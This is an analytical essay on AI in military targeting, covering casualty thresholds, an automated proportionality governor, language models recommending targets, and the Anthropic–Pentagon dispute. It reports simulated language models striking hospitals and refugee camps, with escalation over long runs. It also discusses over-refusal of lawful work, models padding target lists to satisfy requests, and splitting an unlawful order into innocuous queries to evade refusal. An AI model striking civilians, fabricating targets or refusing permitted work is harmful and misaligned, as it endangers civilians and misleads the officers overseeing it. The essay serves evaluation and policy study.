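Two strikes show why it helps to separate the forecast from the judgement. In one, in March 2017, an American aircraft bombed a building in Mosul to kill two Islamic State snipers. The bomb set off explosives that the group had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The officer who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that he would have refused if he had known. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. Avoiding those deaths required better information, not a better theory of proportionality, and software with only the information the officer had could have made the same mistake.

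In the other case, heavy civilian harm was easy to forecast. On 31 October 2023 Israel bombed the Jabalia refugee camp in Gaza to kill a Hamas battalion commander and destroy tunnels. Lattimer (2023), in *Assessing Israel's Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, notes that over 110,000 registered refugees lived on 1.4 square kilometres and that the strike wrecked at least 2,500 square metres. At that density, about 200 people would live in the wrecked area. Some residents had left, but the monitoring group Airwars later counted at least 126 civilians killed. Lattimer argues that the Israeli military must have expected a very high number of civilian deaths. Whether that number was excessive is still disputed.

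Assaad and Dorsey write that designers rarely build safeguards for collateral damage estimates or proportionality into AI systems, and that doing so is arguably not technically possible. This seems too pessimistic about collateral damage estimates, since American analysts have used software for them for years. The claim is much more plausible for judgements of proportionality.

### When a strike needs higher approval

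In the wars after 2001, the United States and its allies used a single number, the *non-combatant casualty value*, to link the estimate of civilian deaths to the decision to strike. If a strike was expected to kill more civilians than that number, the officer in charge had to ask a superior for approval. Depending on the strike, the superior could be the regional commander, the defence secretary or the president.

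The value was a policy threshold in the rules of engagement, not the legal test. If the value is five, a strike that will probably kill three civilians to destroy one supply truck needs no higher approval but may well be unlawful. A strike that will probably kill eight civilians to stop a missile battery from firing on a city needs higher approval but may be lawful.

The US military set numerical limits on expected civilian casualties partly to settle arguments with lawyers. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily that a drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on the first night of the war in Afghanistan, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because four unidentified people were standing near him. Gersten says that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, then held a conference to agree on limits in advance, so that commanders could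 cite a number. The limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003. Later, according to Gersten, it was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level enemy commander.

Gersten also says that when he needed a higher value during the war against Islamic State, he would wake General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for 15, and Austin told him every time to do what he thought best. By his account, the threshold made him consult Austin but never changed the result. This is one officer's recollection, though, and it does not show how many strikes officers dropped or redesigned to avoid making the call.

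The Pentagon removed the value from its doctrine in 2018, saying it had been neither effective nor useful. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch thinks commanders need something like it to force them to discuss civilian deaths at all. Chris Woods of Airwars says there is strong evidence that lower values lead to less harm. David Deptula, a retired general, replies that a value of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and gives the enemy time to commit atrocities. Lattimer reports a different worry, that an upper limit distracts from the duty to minimise harm below it and may even be treated as a licence to kill.

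Israel's experience since 2023 gives that worry some support. According to AAP's *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, the Israeli military let mid-ranking officers order strikes that each put up to 20 civilians at risk. The Jerusalem Post, citing the same investigation, reports that earlier limits had been zero, sometimes five and rarely ten. Dawn reports that the military also dropped a daily limit on the total number of civilians at risk. Without it, officers could put 1,000 people at risk in 50 strikes without asking a superior. The military acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules had changed but said its methods complied with the law.

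American practice has changed again. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports, based on interviews with current and former personnel, that the Trump administration has lowered the level of authorisation required for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) still train analysts in the estimation method, using casualty worksheets, effects tables and software. Rules of engagement are classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether some operations still use a numerical limit.

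The Pentagon has also lost most of the specialists who were supposed to replace the number with something better. A 2022 plan placed staff in the regional commands to study where civilians were and, in some cases, argue against strikes. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the staff shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen. Central Command had 16 and said it needed at least nine, but kept one. In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 people.

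The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives by its deadline and might not be complying with a civilian-harm policy that federal law requires. The Pentagon had also stopped funding a data platform for the programme. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's main civilian-protection centre scrapped a database of civilian harm while developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The assistant may save time, but nobody can check whether the forecasts are accurate without records of past harm.

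### The governor's table

Arkin's team automated both the forecast and the judgement. Once a proposed attack has passed the earlier checks, the governor looks for an acceptable way to carry it out:

1. Choose the most effective weapon for the target.
2. List the release positions from which that weapon would destroy the target, and discard any that would break a prohibition, such as the one that protects hospitals.
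3. Estimate the harm from each remaining position and keep the position with the least.
4. Look up in a table whether the target is important enough to permit that much harm. If it is, attack. Otherwise, repeat the search with the next most effective weapon, and hold fire if none is left.

The table, whose values are hypothetical, compares five levels of "military necessity", which measure the target's importance, with four levels of collateral damage.

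| Necessity | No damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

In the demonstration, a simulated drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 guided bombs. The convoy's necessity is 2, so the table permits only low damage.

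The governor starts with the GBU-12, which has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy, according to the team's invented statistics. It discards a release position that would damage the hospital, because that would break a prohibition. Damage to the apartment building would be too much for a target of this importance. The governor then finds a position that spares both buildings, although the blast may kill the people in the taxi. It counts these possible deaths as low damage and permits the attack.

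The people in the taxi are at risk partly because of the order in which the governor searches. It minimises harm for one weapon at a time and stops at the first weapon that the table permits, so it never evaluates the Hellfire. In the team's statistics, a Hellfire endangers noncombatants within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. Hellfires might therefore have spared the taxi, but each has only a 20% chance of destroying the convoy. If the chances are independent, four missiles would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of destroying it.

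A commander could reasonably argue for either weapon. But the duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon, and this algorithm can pick the bomb without comparing it with the alternative. Programmers could make it compare every weapon before choosing, but they would then have to decide how much lower a chance of success to accept to spare the people in the taxi.

The algorithm also searches over weapons and release positions but not over times, so it can't consider waiting, even though the taxi might drive away in five minutes. In Van Hoofstat's example, waiting for night protected civilians more than any change of release position is likely to, and a person planning the convoy attack would at least consider a delay.

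The table contains answers to several moral questions but no argument for them. At level 5 it permits high damage, and "high" has no upper limit. If the convoy were carrying a weapon important enough for level 5, the table would permit the governor to destroy the apartment building with everyone inside. Under the law, civilian deaths count however important the target is. Levels 3 and 4 permit exactly the same damage, so it makes no difference which of them an officer chooses, but choosing 3 instead of 2 could lead to many more deaths. Arkin's team call the convoy's necessity "relatively low" in one place and "moderate" in another.

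The governor combines damage to buildings and casualties into a single measure of "carnage" before it uses the table, so someone has to choose how many ruined houses count as much as one death. None of these choices is a programming error. The software can look up an entry in the table instantly because people already made the judgement for a demonstration.

### Why experts disagree about "excessive"

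Lattimer writes the legal test as an inequality, in which expected civilian harm must not exceed the anticipated military advantage. The two sides have no common unit. To compute the test, a programmer would need something like

*H* ≤ *kM*

where *H* is the expected number of civilian deaths, *M* is the military value of the target and *k* is the number of deaths that one unit of military value can justify. The forecast supplies *H*. Nobody has an agreed scale for *M*, and nobody can say what *k* should be.

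De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) hoped that experts could weigh civilian harm against military advantage. In *Unreliable Protection*, they asked participants how much harm to civilians was acceptable in two wartime scenarios. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the experts were 289 academics from 11 countries who specialise in the law or ethics of war, and the other participants were 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 US citizens. The researchers examined whether the experts agreed with one another, whether their answers responded to relevant facts, and whether they resisted bias.

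The academics and officers responded to relevant facts as they should, while the ordinary people did not. But neither the academics nor the officers came reasonably close to agreement on their judgements. They agreed that a more valuable target can justify more harm, but not on the formula's *k*. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said the team had thought experts would help them find this coefficient, "but they couldn't."

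*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an experiment with 331 lawyers and legal academics, similarly found that judgements about the proportionality of targeted killings respond to relevant facts. This supports the more encouraging part of the earlier result, that experts understand what the rule is about.

The survey used only two scenarios, and its participants had no intelligence staff to question and no troops under fire. Real commanders might agree more, because they share training and orders, or less, because they are under pressure. The answers also do not predict policy, since an order from above can matter more than what individual officers think is acceptable. Israeli officers in the study tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did, yet three years after its publication the Israeli military reportedly raised its limit to 20.

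The disagreement is a serious problem for anyone who wants to train software on commanders' decisions. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would have concluded, and a model could learn to predict what commanders usually conclude. But if half of them would accept two deaths and the other half 20, a model that predicts the average, 11, matches nobody's judgement. If its designers train it on one army's decisions, it will learn that army's tolerance for civilian deaths, which a court may later find unlawful.

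A defender of automation could reply that disagreement among people is a reason to use software. At present, a family's safety may depend on which officer is on duty, whereas a table of values gives the same answer every time. Consistency has some merit, and it would at least let lawyers examine one set of values instead of hundreds of private ones. It is also dangerous, because a value that is too permissive affects every strike, while a cautious human officer will sometimes refuse one.

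Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute draws a different conclusion from the study. Since nobody can agree on a number, he says, armed forces should concentrate on the process before an attack and on investigating the harm afterwards. This is sensible, and software could help by recording each estimate and the reasons for each approval. But even after a careful process, an officer still has to judge whether 12 deaths are too many.

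### One target in a larger war

The value of a target also depends on plans and events elsewhere in the war that the weapon's sensors can't detect. An enemy radar is worth a lot if friendly aircraft will cross its area tonight and almost nothing if the air campaign ended this morning.

Lawyers disagree about how much of this wider picture may count in the weighing. Lattimer insists that the test applies to each attack and that the advantage must be concrete and direct. He acknowledges some uncertainty about how far Israel values each target by its contribution to the whole campaign. A commander who takes a broader view can justify more harm, since almost any strike helps a little towards winning. Software that scored advantage by its contribution to victory could therefore approve nearly any strike.

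Assessing each attack separately can miss harm that builds up over many attacks. Lattimer quotes a description of the civilian toll in Mosul and Raqqa as "death by a thousand proportional strikes". The governor's table has the same limitation. Designers could add a limit on total civilian deaths across attacks, much like the daily limit that the Israeli military reportedly dropped, but people would again have to choose the number.

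### Setting the limit before launch

The most practical reply to all these objections is to have people make the judgement beforehand. Before launching a radar-hunting munition, a commander decides how much civilian harm destroying the radar could justify that night and enters a limit. The software only has to forecast the harm and call off the attack if the forecast is above the limit. Nobody has to find a universal *k*, because the commander's limit applies only to one target, in one place, for a few hours.

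This limit resembles the old casualty value, but Gersten could telephone a general when he wanted to exceed that number. A munition without a radio link cannot get permission, so it must never exceed its limit. The software should still look for the least harmful attack below the limit, because the limit does not justify every attack that stays under it. The commander's judgement should also expire, because a limit that was reasonable at dusk may be far too high by dawn if destroying the radar no longer offers a military advantage.

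Averages can also hide the worst outcome. Suppose the software estimates a 10% chance that a bus with 40 people will reach the truck before the munition does. The average is four deaths, which is below a limit of five, but the actual toll would be either zero or 40. A commander willing to accept four deaths might not accept a 10% chance of 40. The software would need a separate limit on the worst plausible outcome, and someone would have to decide what counts as plausible.

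A limit of zero avoids most of this, because the software holds fire whenever it predicts any civilian death and so has no harm to weigh. For ships at sea or radars in a desert, this would hinder the attacker little. In a city it would rule out many lawful strikes, and Deptula's objection would apply, since an enemy could protect a launcher by parking it beside a house. Even a limit of zero depends on the forecast, so it would have protected the people in the Mosul building only if somebody had known they were there.

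## Language models that recommend targets

A commander who sets a limit on civilian harm before launch relies on intelligence that somebody else has read, sorted and summarised. Armed forces have begun to use large language models for that work. These programs learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text, and include the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model used this way is a decision-support system, because a person still approves each strike.

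### From overnight reports to a ranked list

Suppose an intelligence officer has 400 reports from the past night, including intercepted calls, drone crews' notes and informants' messages, and asks a language model where the enemy's air-defence radars are. The model produces a one-page summary with three probable sites. The officer then asks for courses of action, the military term for alternative plans, and the model suggests striking tonight, striking at dawn, or jamming the radars without striking them. When the officer asks which radar matters most, the model ranks the truck-mounted radar at the edge of the town first because friendly aircraft will pass it at midnight.

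Each step uses the output of the one before, so if the summary omits a report that two families are sheltering beside the truck, the plans and the ranking will leave them out too. An officer can check the video when a classifier labels a broom as a rifle, but to find an omission from a summary, the officer would have to go back to the 400 reports, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

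Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, lists American programmes of this kind. Thunderforge, a pilot project that the Pentagon awarded to Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril in March 2025, is meant to draft operations plans and orders and to test courses of action in automated wargames. Defense Llama is a version of Meta's language model that Scale AI adapted for military planning. The list is based on public information up to mid-2025, so it is more informative about what the Pentagon bought than about how officers use it. Assaad and Dorsey point out that Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video and that operators later used it for targeting, so the original purpose of such software can be a poor guide to its eventual use. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the military says that humans make the final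 decisions.

### Training for a different job

After a model has learned from text, its developers train it further to be "helpful and harmless". They reward answers that do what the user asked and refusals of dangerous requests. The dangerous requests they have in mind mostly come from civilians, such as someone asking how to build a bomb, but a targeting officer asks for help killing people as a normal part of the job.

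A model with this training may refuse lawful work. For instance, it may decline to estimate how many soldiers sleep in a barracks because the question resembles planning a murder. It may also be too helpful. If a colonel asks for ten targets but the reports support only six, a model that learned to satisfy requests may supply ten.

One documented case of unwanted refusals involved a civilian agency. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. An agency that studies dangerous diseases presumably has to ask questions that would look suspicious from most other users.

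Researchers have started to test refusals on military tasks. Drinkall describes work by Mavi and colleagues (2025), who gave models unlawful targeting orders and treated refusals as a sign of alignment with the law. But on a test made up only of unlawful orders, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A useful test also needs lawful requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers send a model 900 lawful requests and 100 unlawful ones:

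| | Unlawful requests refused (of 100) | Lawful requests refused (of 900) | Share of refusals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 270 | 26% |
| Model B | 80 | 18 | 82% |

Model A lets fewer unlawful requests through than Model B, which makes it look safer, but about three in four of its refusals are mistaken. Officers would learn this and reword their requests until it complied, or switch to another model. They would have reason to take Model B's refusals seriously.

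Even a model that scores well on both measures can refuse an unlawful order only if it recognises the order as unlawful. An officer who wanted to bomb a clinic could ask when the most people visit a certain building and later, in a separate conversation, ask for the best weapon against a building of that size. Either request could be lawful on its own. This weakens the case for relying on a language model to refuse unlawful orders, which is otherwise much like the case for building a check into a munition.

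### Ninety simulated wars

Drinkall's own experiment placed models in a simulated war and recorded which targets they chose. It did not involve orders that a model could refuse. He adapted the method from Rivera and colleagues (2024), who had studied whether language models escalate simulated crises.

Each simulation had six fictional nations, all run by copies of the same model, and lasted 14 turns. It began with a country called Oceana launching a surprise attack on its neighbour Eastland. On each turn, every nation could send any number of messages and choose up to three actions from a menu of 30, with a justification of fewer than 30 words. Another language model then wrote a short account of the consequences, which the nations received before their next turn. Drinkall tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. He ran 30 simulations with each model, setting ten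 in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

Half of the 30 actions were strikes. Five were on military targets such as an airbase, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" targets such as a bridge or power station, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Attacks on dual-use targets can be lawful but require careful assessment.

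Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian target a "simulated non-combatant casualty value", or SNCV, modelled on the American threshold for expected civilian deaths. The values run from 5 for a bridge to 30 for a railway station, and from 64 to 221 for civilian targets. He used four metrics, where *R* is the number of simulations:

- The *Civilian Target Rate* is the average number of strikes on civilian targets per simulation, (1/*R*) Σ *C*ᵣ, where *C*ᵣ is the number of such strikes in simulation *r*.
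- The *Dual-use Target Rate* is the same average for dual-use targets, (1/*R*) Σ *D*ᵣ.
- *Mean SNCV* is the average casualty value of all the dual-use and civilian strikes that a model chose.
- *Max SNCV* takes the deadliest dual-use or civilian strike in each simulation and averages these values over the simulations.

All three models attacked civilian targets. The share of simulations with at least one such attack, which Drinkall calls the breach rate, ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%.

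| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a civilian strike | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Mean SNCV, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Mean SNCV, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |
| Turns 1–4 with a civilian strike | 6.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
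| Turns 10–14 with a civilian strike | 47.3% | 16.0% | 12.7% |

Over whole simulations, mean SNCV was 28.4 for LLaMA-3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. LLaMA-3.1 also had the highest Max SNCV. Region made little difference, although two of the models struck fewer dual-use targets in the South China Sea than in Eastern Europe. With 30 simulations per model, some of the gaps could be due to chance. In Drinkall's statistical tests, LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 differed significantly in civilian strikes per simulation, but GPT-4o did not differ significantly from either.

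Across all models, mean SNCV rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Most of that rise probably came from models choosing civilian targets more often, rather than choosing deadlier targets of the same kind. The share of turns with a strike on a civilian target rose from 2.5% to 25.3%. Every civilian target has an SNCV of at least 64 and no dual-use target has an SNCV above 30, so even a few more strikes on civilian targets raise the mean a lot.

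The menu described the refugee camp option as a strike on a displaced-persons settlement "causing extensive civilian harm", so these strikes cannot have been recognition errors like those image classifiers make. On every turn the models could have waited or opened peace talks instead. Doing well in an exam on the law of war, like the one Johns and colleagues set, is different from acting on that law when nobody has mentioned it.

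### What the menu and prompts leave open

The prompt in these simulations told each model that it was the "decision authority" of its nation and that it should treat its decisions as if they had real consequences for human lives. It didn't mention the law of war or rules of engagement, which a military planning system would presumably have in its instructions. Adding one sentence about them might have prevented nearly all the civilian strikes, or it might have stopped working by the tenth turn, and this would be inexpensive to test.

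The menu of actions is a bigger problem. Drinkall acknowledges that offering 15 strikes among 30 actions may have encouraged aggression. The menu also included five attacks on civilians, whereas a planning staff would never list a refugee camp among its options. The experiment did not test whether a model proposes unlawful targets without such a menu, which a targeting officer would want to know. LLaMA-3.1's 3.47 civilian strikes would be a terrible record for an army, even though they would make up only about 1.4% of the 252 actions in a simulation if every nation had used all its actions.

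The models were also playing assigned roles. Oceana's profile described a country that was prepared to escalate and saw military dominance as the clearest path to security. A model that plays an aggressor convincingly may bomb a hospital because aggressors in its training text do. The published results do not show which nations chose the civilian strikes, so readers can't compare Oceana's behaviour with that of Nemoris, the peace mediator. Because the same model ran all six nations, each copy was responding to the others' violence. The escalation came from the interaction of the whole group, and a single model advising a human staff might behave quite differently.

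The casualty values are rough, as Drinkall says. Each is the average death toll of three of the deadliest comparable events in a conflict database. The hospital's value of 210 comes from attacks that killed 471, 100 and 60 people, and without the first it would be 80. The paper is also inconsistent about which civilian targets have the values 64 and 86.

Mean SNCV can also fall when a model kills more people. A model that bombed one hospital would score 210, but if it also bombed 40 bridges, its score would fall to 10. A total for each simulation would have been easier to interpret. Strikes on military targets have no casualty value, so the civilian workers in a weapons factory are not counted.

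Drinkall provides no human baseline. Officers given the same options might also have struck dual-use targets about 16 times per simulation. Drinkall does cite a wargaming experiment by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) that compared language models with national security experts and found that the two groups differed in how aggressive they were and how readily they suggested autonomous weapons.

Newer models have replaced all three that Drinkall tested, and armed forces adapt models before using them, so his figures are not a reliable guide to the error rates of systems in service today. Two of his findings are more likely to hold for newer models. Models from different companies behaved differently in identical crises, so an armed force that picks a supplier is also choosing how its software tends to treat civilians. The models' behaviour also got worse over long exchanges, so testing them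 with single questions could miss the problem.

### How often people catch the mistakes

A bad recommendation harms nobody if the reviewing officer rejects it, so the safety of these systems depends on how many bad recommendations they make and what share of them reviewers catch. Suppose a model lists 100 targets, ten of them wrong, and a reviewer with an hour for each catches eight. Two wrong strikes go ahead. If the model lists 1,000 targets with the same error rate, the reviewer has much less time for each and might catch only 30 of the 100 wrong ones. Seventy wrong strikes then go ahead, although the software is as accurate as before.

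In April 2024 +972 Magazine reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system had marked, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that its analysts examine targets independently. Assaad and Dorsey also rely on reporting from Gaza when they write that systems that generate many targets have contributed to strikes that increased civilian harm. These reports show that hurried review is a real danger, but they do not give the share of the systems' errors that officers corrected.

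People tend to rely too much on automated suggestions and disregard information that contradicts them, which psychologists call *automation bias*. Drinkall summarises research suggesting that this bias gets worse when people are overloaded, short of time and facing high stakes, as they are in most military headquarters. He adds that a language model's fluent justifications may persuade a reviewer who would have questioned a bare score. This seems plausible, but his study included no human reviewers. He proposes a standard of "meaningful human deliberation", under which the officer has enough time, and knows enough about the system's limits, to compare its recommendations critically.

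More time alone will not help a reviewer who sees only what the model wrote. If the model's summary omits two families beside a radar truck, an officer could study it for an hour and still approve the strike. To check the recommendation properly, the officer needs some evidence that does not come from the model, such as the original reports or new drone footage.

Armed forces could test the officers who review recommendations by planting some that are known to be wrong and counting how many get approved, much as airports insert false images of weapons into baggage X-rays to test their screeners. They could also ask some officers to judge the evidence before seeing the recommendation, and compare their decisions with those of officers who saw the recommendation first. A high approval rate is a poor measure of how well officers review, because it could reflect either good software or careless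 officers.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Developers have several ways to limit what their models do in war. Commercial Claude has three layers of protection: its training, safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers agree to follow. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used a separate version called Claude Gov since March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the monitoring software in that version cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the risk scores it records. The usage policy is purely contractual. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

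As of January 2026, Anthropic's policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess how the Pentagon ran its operations. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that its concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use a wartime production law to compel it to provide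 the model without restrictions. Amodei answered publicly that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. He formally designated it a supply chain risk in March, under two laws.

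The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under one law, along with the wider bans. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, but accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation.

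On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive.

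### Who should set a model's limits

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability: voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can remove the head of a software company. If every supplier set its own terms, a commander would have to know which operations each model's terms allowed. The Pentagon also worries about reliability. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had suggested in a December 2025 meeting that the military could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. An officer with missiles in the air can't wait for a supplier to approve an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

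Judge Gregory Katsas of the appeals court warned that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause operations to fail. The evidence before Lin was that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Katsas's concern is stronger if he meant refusals learned in training, which stay in the model wherever it runs. But the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and a contract clause about autonomous weapons does not change how often a model refuses.

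Anthropic argues partly as a manufacturer, because developers see failures in training and testing that a customer may not. The company that builds an aircraft engine similarly says how hot it can safely run, and air forces do not usually regard this as a veto over their missions. However, an air force can test the engine itself and decide to accept the risk in an emergency, and the Pentagon wants the same freedom with a language model. Anthropic's reasons were also partly moral. It told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and it argued that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. The moral objection could last indefinitely, even though the technical one should weaken as models become more reliable.

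"All lawful uses" is also a looser limit than it sounds, because the law of war leaves much to the judgement of the government applying it. But a company's own limit binds only that company, so if one supplier declines, the Pentagon can buy from another whose model may be worse at sparing civilians. A law that applied to every supplier would avoid this, and voters could remove the lawmakers who passed it.

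Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed less about autonomous weapons than their dispute suggests. According to Fox News, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether a contract should say so. Neither of Anthropic's two limits appears to cover a model that recommends targets to an officer, so the terms the Pentagon rejected would apparently have allowed an officer to approve 1,000 of Claude's recommendations at 20 seconds each. When Michael complained that someone at Anthropic had questioned the use of its technology in an operation, Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection.

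## Human judgement and limits on where weapons are used

An officer who approves recommended targets decides on one strike at a time, whereas an officer who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge all its possible strikes in advance. That officer can still make the legal judgement, rather than leave it to software, as long as the facts behind it hold until the weapon attacks. Limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks help ensure that they do. Engineers can build such limits much more easily than software that judges whether an attack is proportionate, because a limit such as a timer involves no legal judgement and testers can check that it works.

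### When a judgement expires

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a naval officer wants to destroy the air-defence radar on an enemy warship, using a loitering munition that dives at that radar's signal. A patrol aircraft has found the warship inside a square of open sea 20 kilometres across, and sees no other vessel within 60 kilometres of the square. Merchant ships in the region travel at up to 40 kilometres per hour. If the nearest civilians are at a distance *d* from the search area and can move at a speed *v*, none of them can enter it before

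*t* = *d* / *v*

Here *t* is an hour and a half, counted from when the aircraft looks, not from when the officer launches the munition. If the report is half an hour old at launch and the munition needs 15 minutes to arrive, it can search for 45 minutes. The officer might set it to ditch in the sea after 40 minutes of searching.

Now suppose the radar is on a truck at the edge of a town. Drone video shows nobody within 100 metres, which is as far as the blast could hurt anyone. A person walking at 5 kilometres per hour covers 100 metres in 72 seconds, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour takes about seven. Someone could enter that area before the munition reached the town, so the judgement that nobody was close enough to be hurt might no longer hold when it arrived. The truck could also drive off and start transmitting beside a school, where its signal would match the target profile just as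 well.

Other parts of the judgement stay valid for longer. The radar will probably remain a military objective for weeks, and the reason for attacking it may last until friendly aircraft have passed at midnight. But the whole judgement is valid only as long as its shortest-lived assumption holds, and over the town that assumption is that nobody is near the truck.

The officer can make the judgement last longer by assuming a worse case, such as that up to ten people could be within range of the blast wherever the truck stops in the search area. If destroying the radar would justify ten deaths, the judgement holds until midnight, however people move around. If it would justify only two, the officer should not launch on that assumption, even though the street may well turn out to be empty. A week of video showing that the streets empty after curfew would support a less pessimistic assumption,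 at least until something draws people outside.

A strike can draw people outside. If a reusable drone with six missiles destroys a radar, neighbours and ambulance crews may run towards the burning truck. If a second radar then starts transmitting 50 metres away, the drone's next missile would land among them. Limiting the drone to one attack means the officer has to look again before it can make another. A munition that destroys itself when it attacks can only attack once anyway.

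These limits also depend on things the officer may get wrong. If the enemy is jamming a munition's satellite navigation, the munition's estimate of its position may be inaccurate. If that estimate could be off by two kilometres, the boundary has to be set two kilometres inside the area that the officer judged. The limits do not protect people inside the boundary whom the officer failed to consider, such as the crew of a wooden fishing boat that the patrol aircraft missed. An officer under pressure can also enter a huge area and a limit of 12 hours, and the software will enforce those limits even though they were badly judged.

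The munition's camera records the street in the last seconds before impact, while the officer saw it half an hour earlier. This newer information is a reason to add a check rather than remove the limits. The officer can judge the attack beforehand and let the software cancel it if a bus appears, much as Galliott and Scholz propose for protected symbols. The software still cannot extend the search or pick a different kind of target.

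### Control, judgement and command

Most governments agree that people should remain in charge of autonomous weapons, but they describe this in different phrases, which imply different requirements for designers.

Campaigners and many governments have long called for "meaningful human control", but the phrase has no agreed definition. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier reviews to list what most versions require. Designers must give a trained operator clear and reliable information, a way to change the weapon's instructions or stop it, and enough time to do so. They must also test the weapon until its behaviour is predictable, and somebody must be accountable at every stage from design to disposal.

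A munition with no radio link could pass this test if limits set before launch count as control, but not if control means being able to intervene after launch. The warship example favours the looser reading, since an operator watching an empty sea for 40 minutes would add little. But over the town, an operator with live video who did not simply defer to the machine could save a busload of people.

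The United States prefers the word "judgment". The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, this means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not control it manually. The directive does not require a human in the loop, and its definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that no operator can stop. A Pentagon official nevertheless told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human is always "in the loop".

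The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the attack or ask the operator before continuing. Its controls must show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will, and its makers must test it against enemies who adapt.

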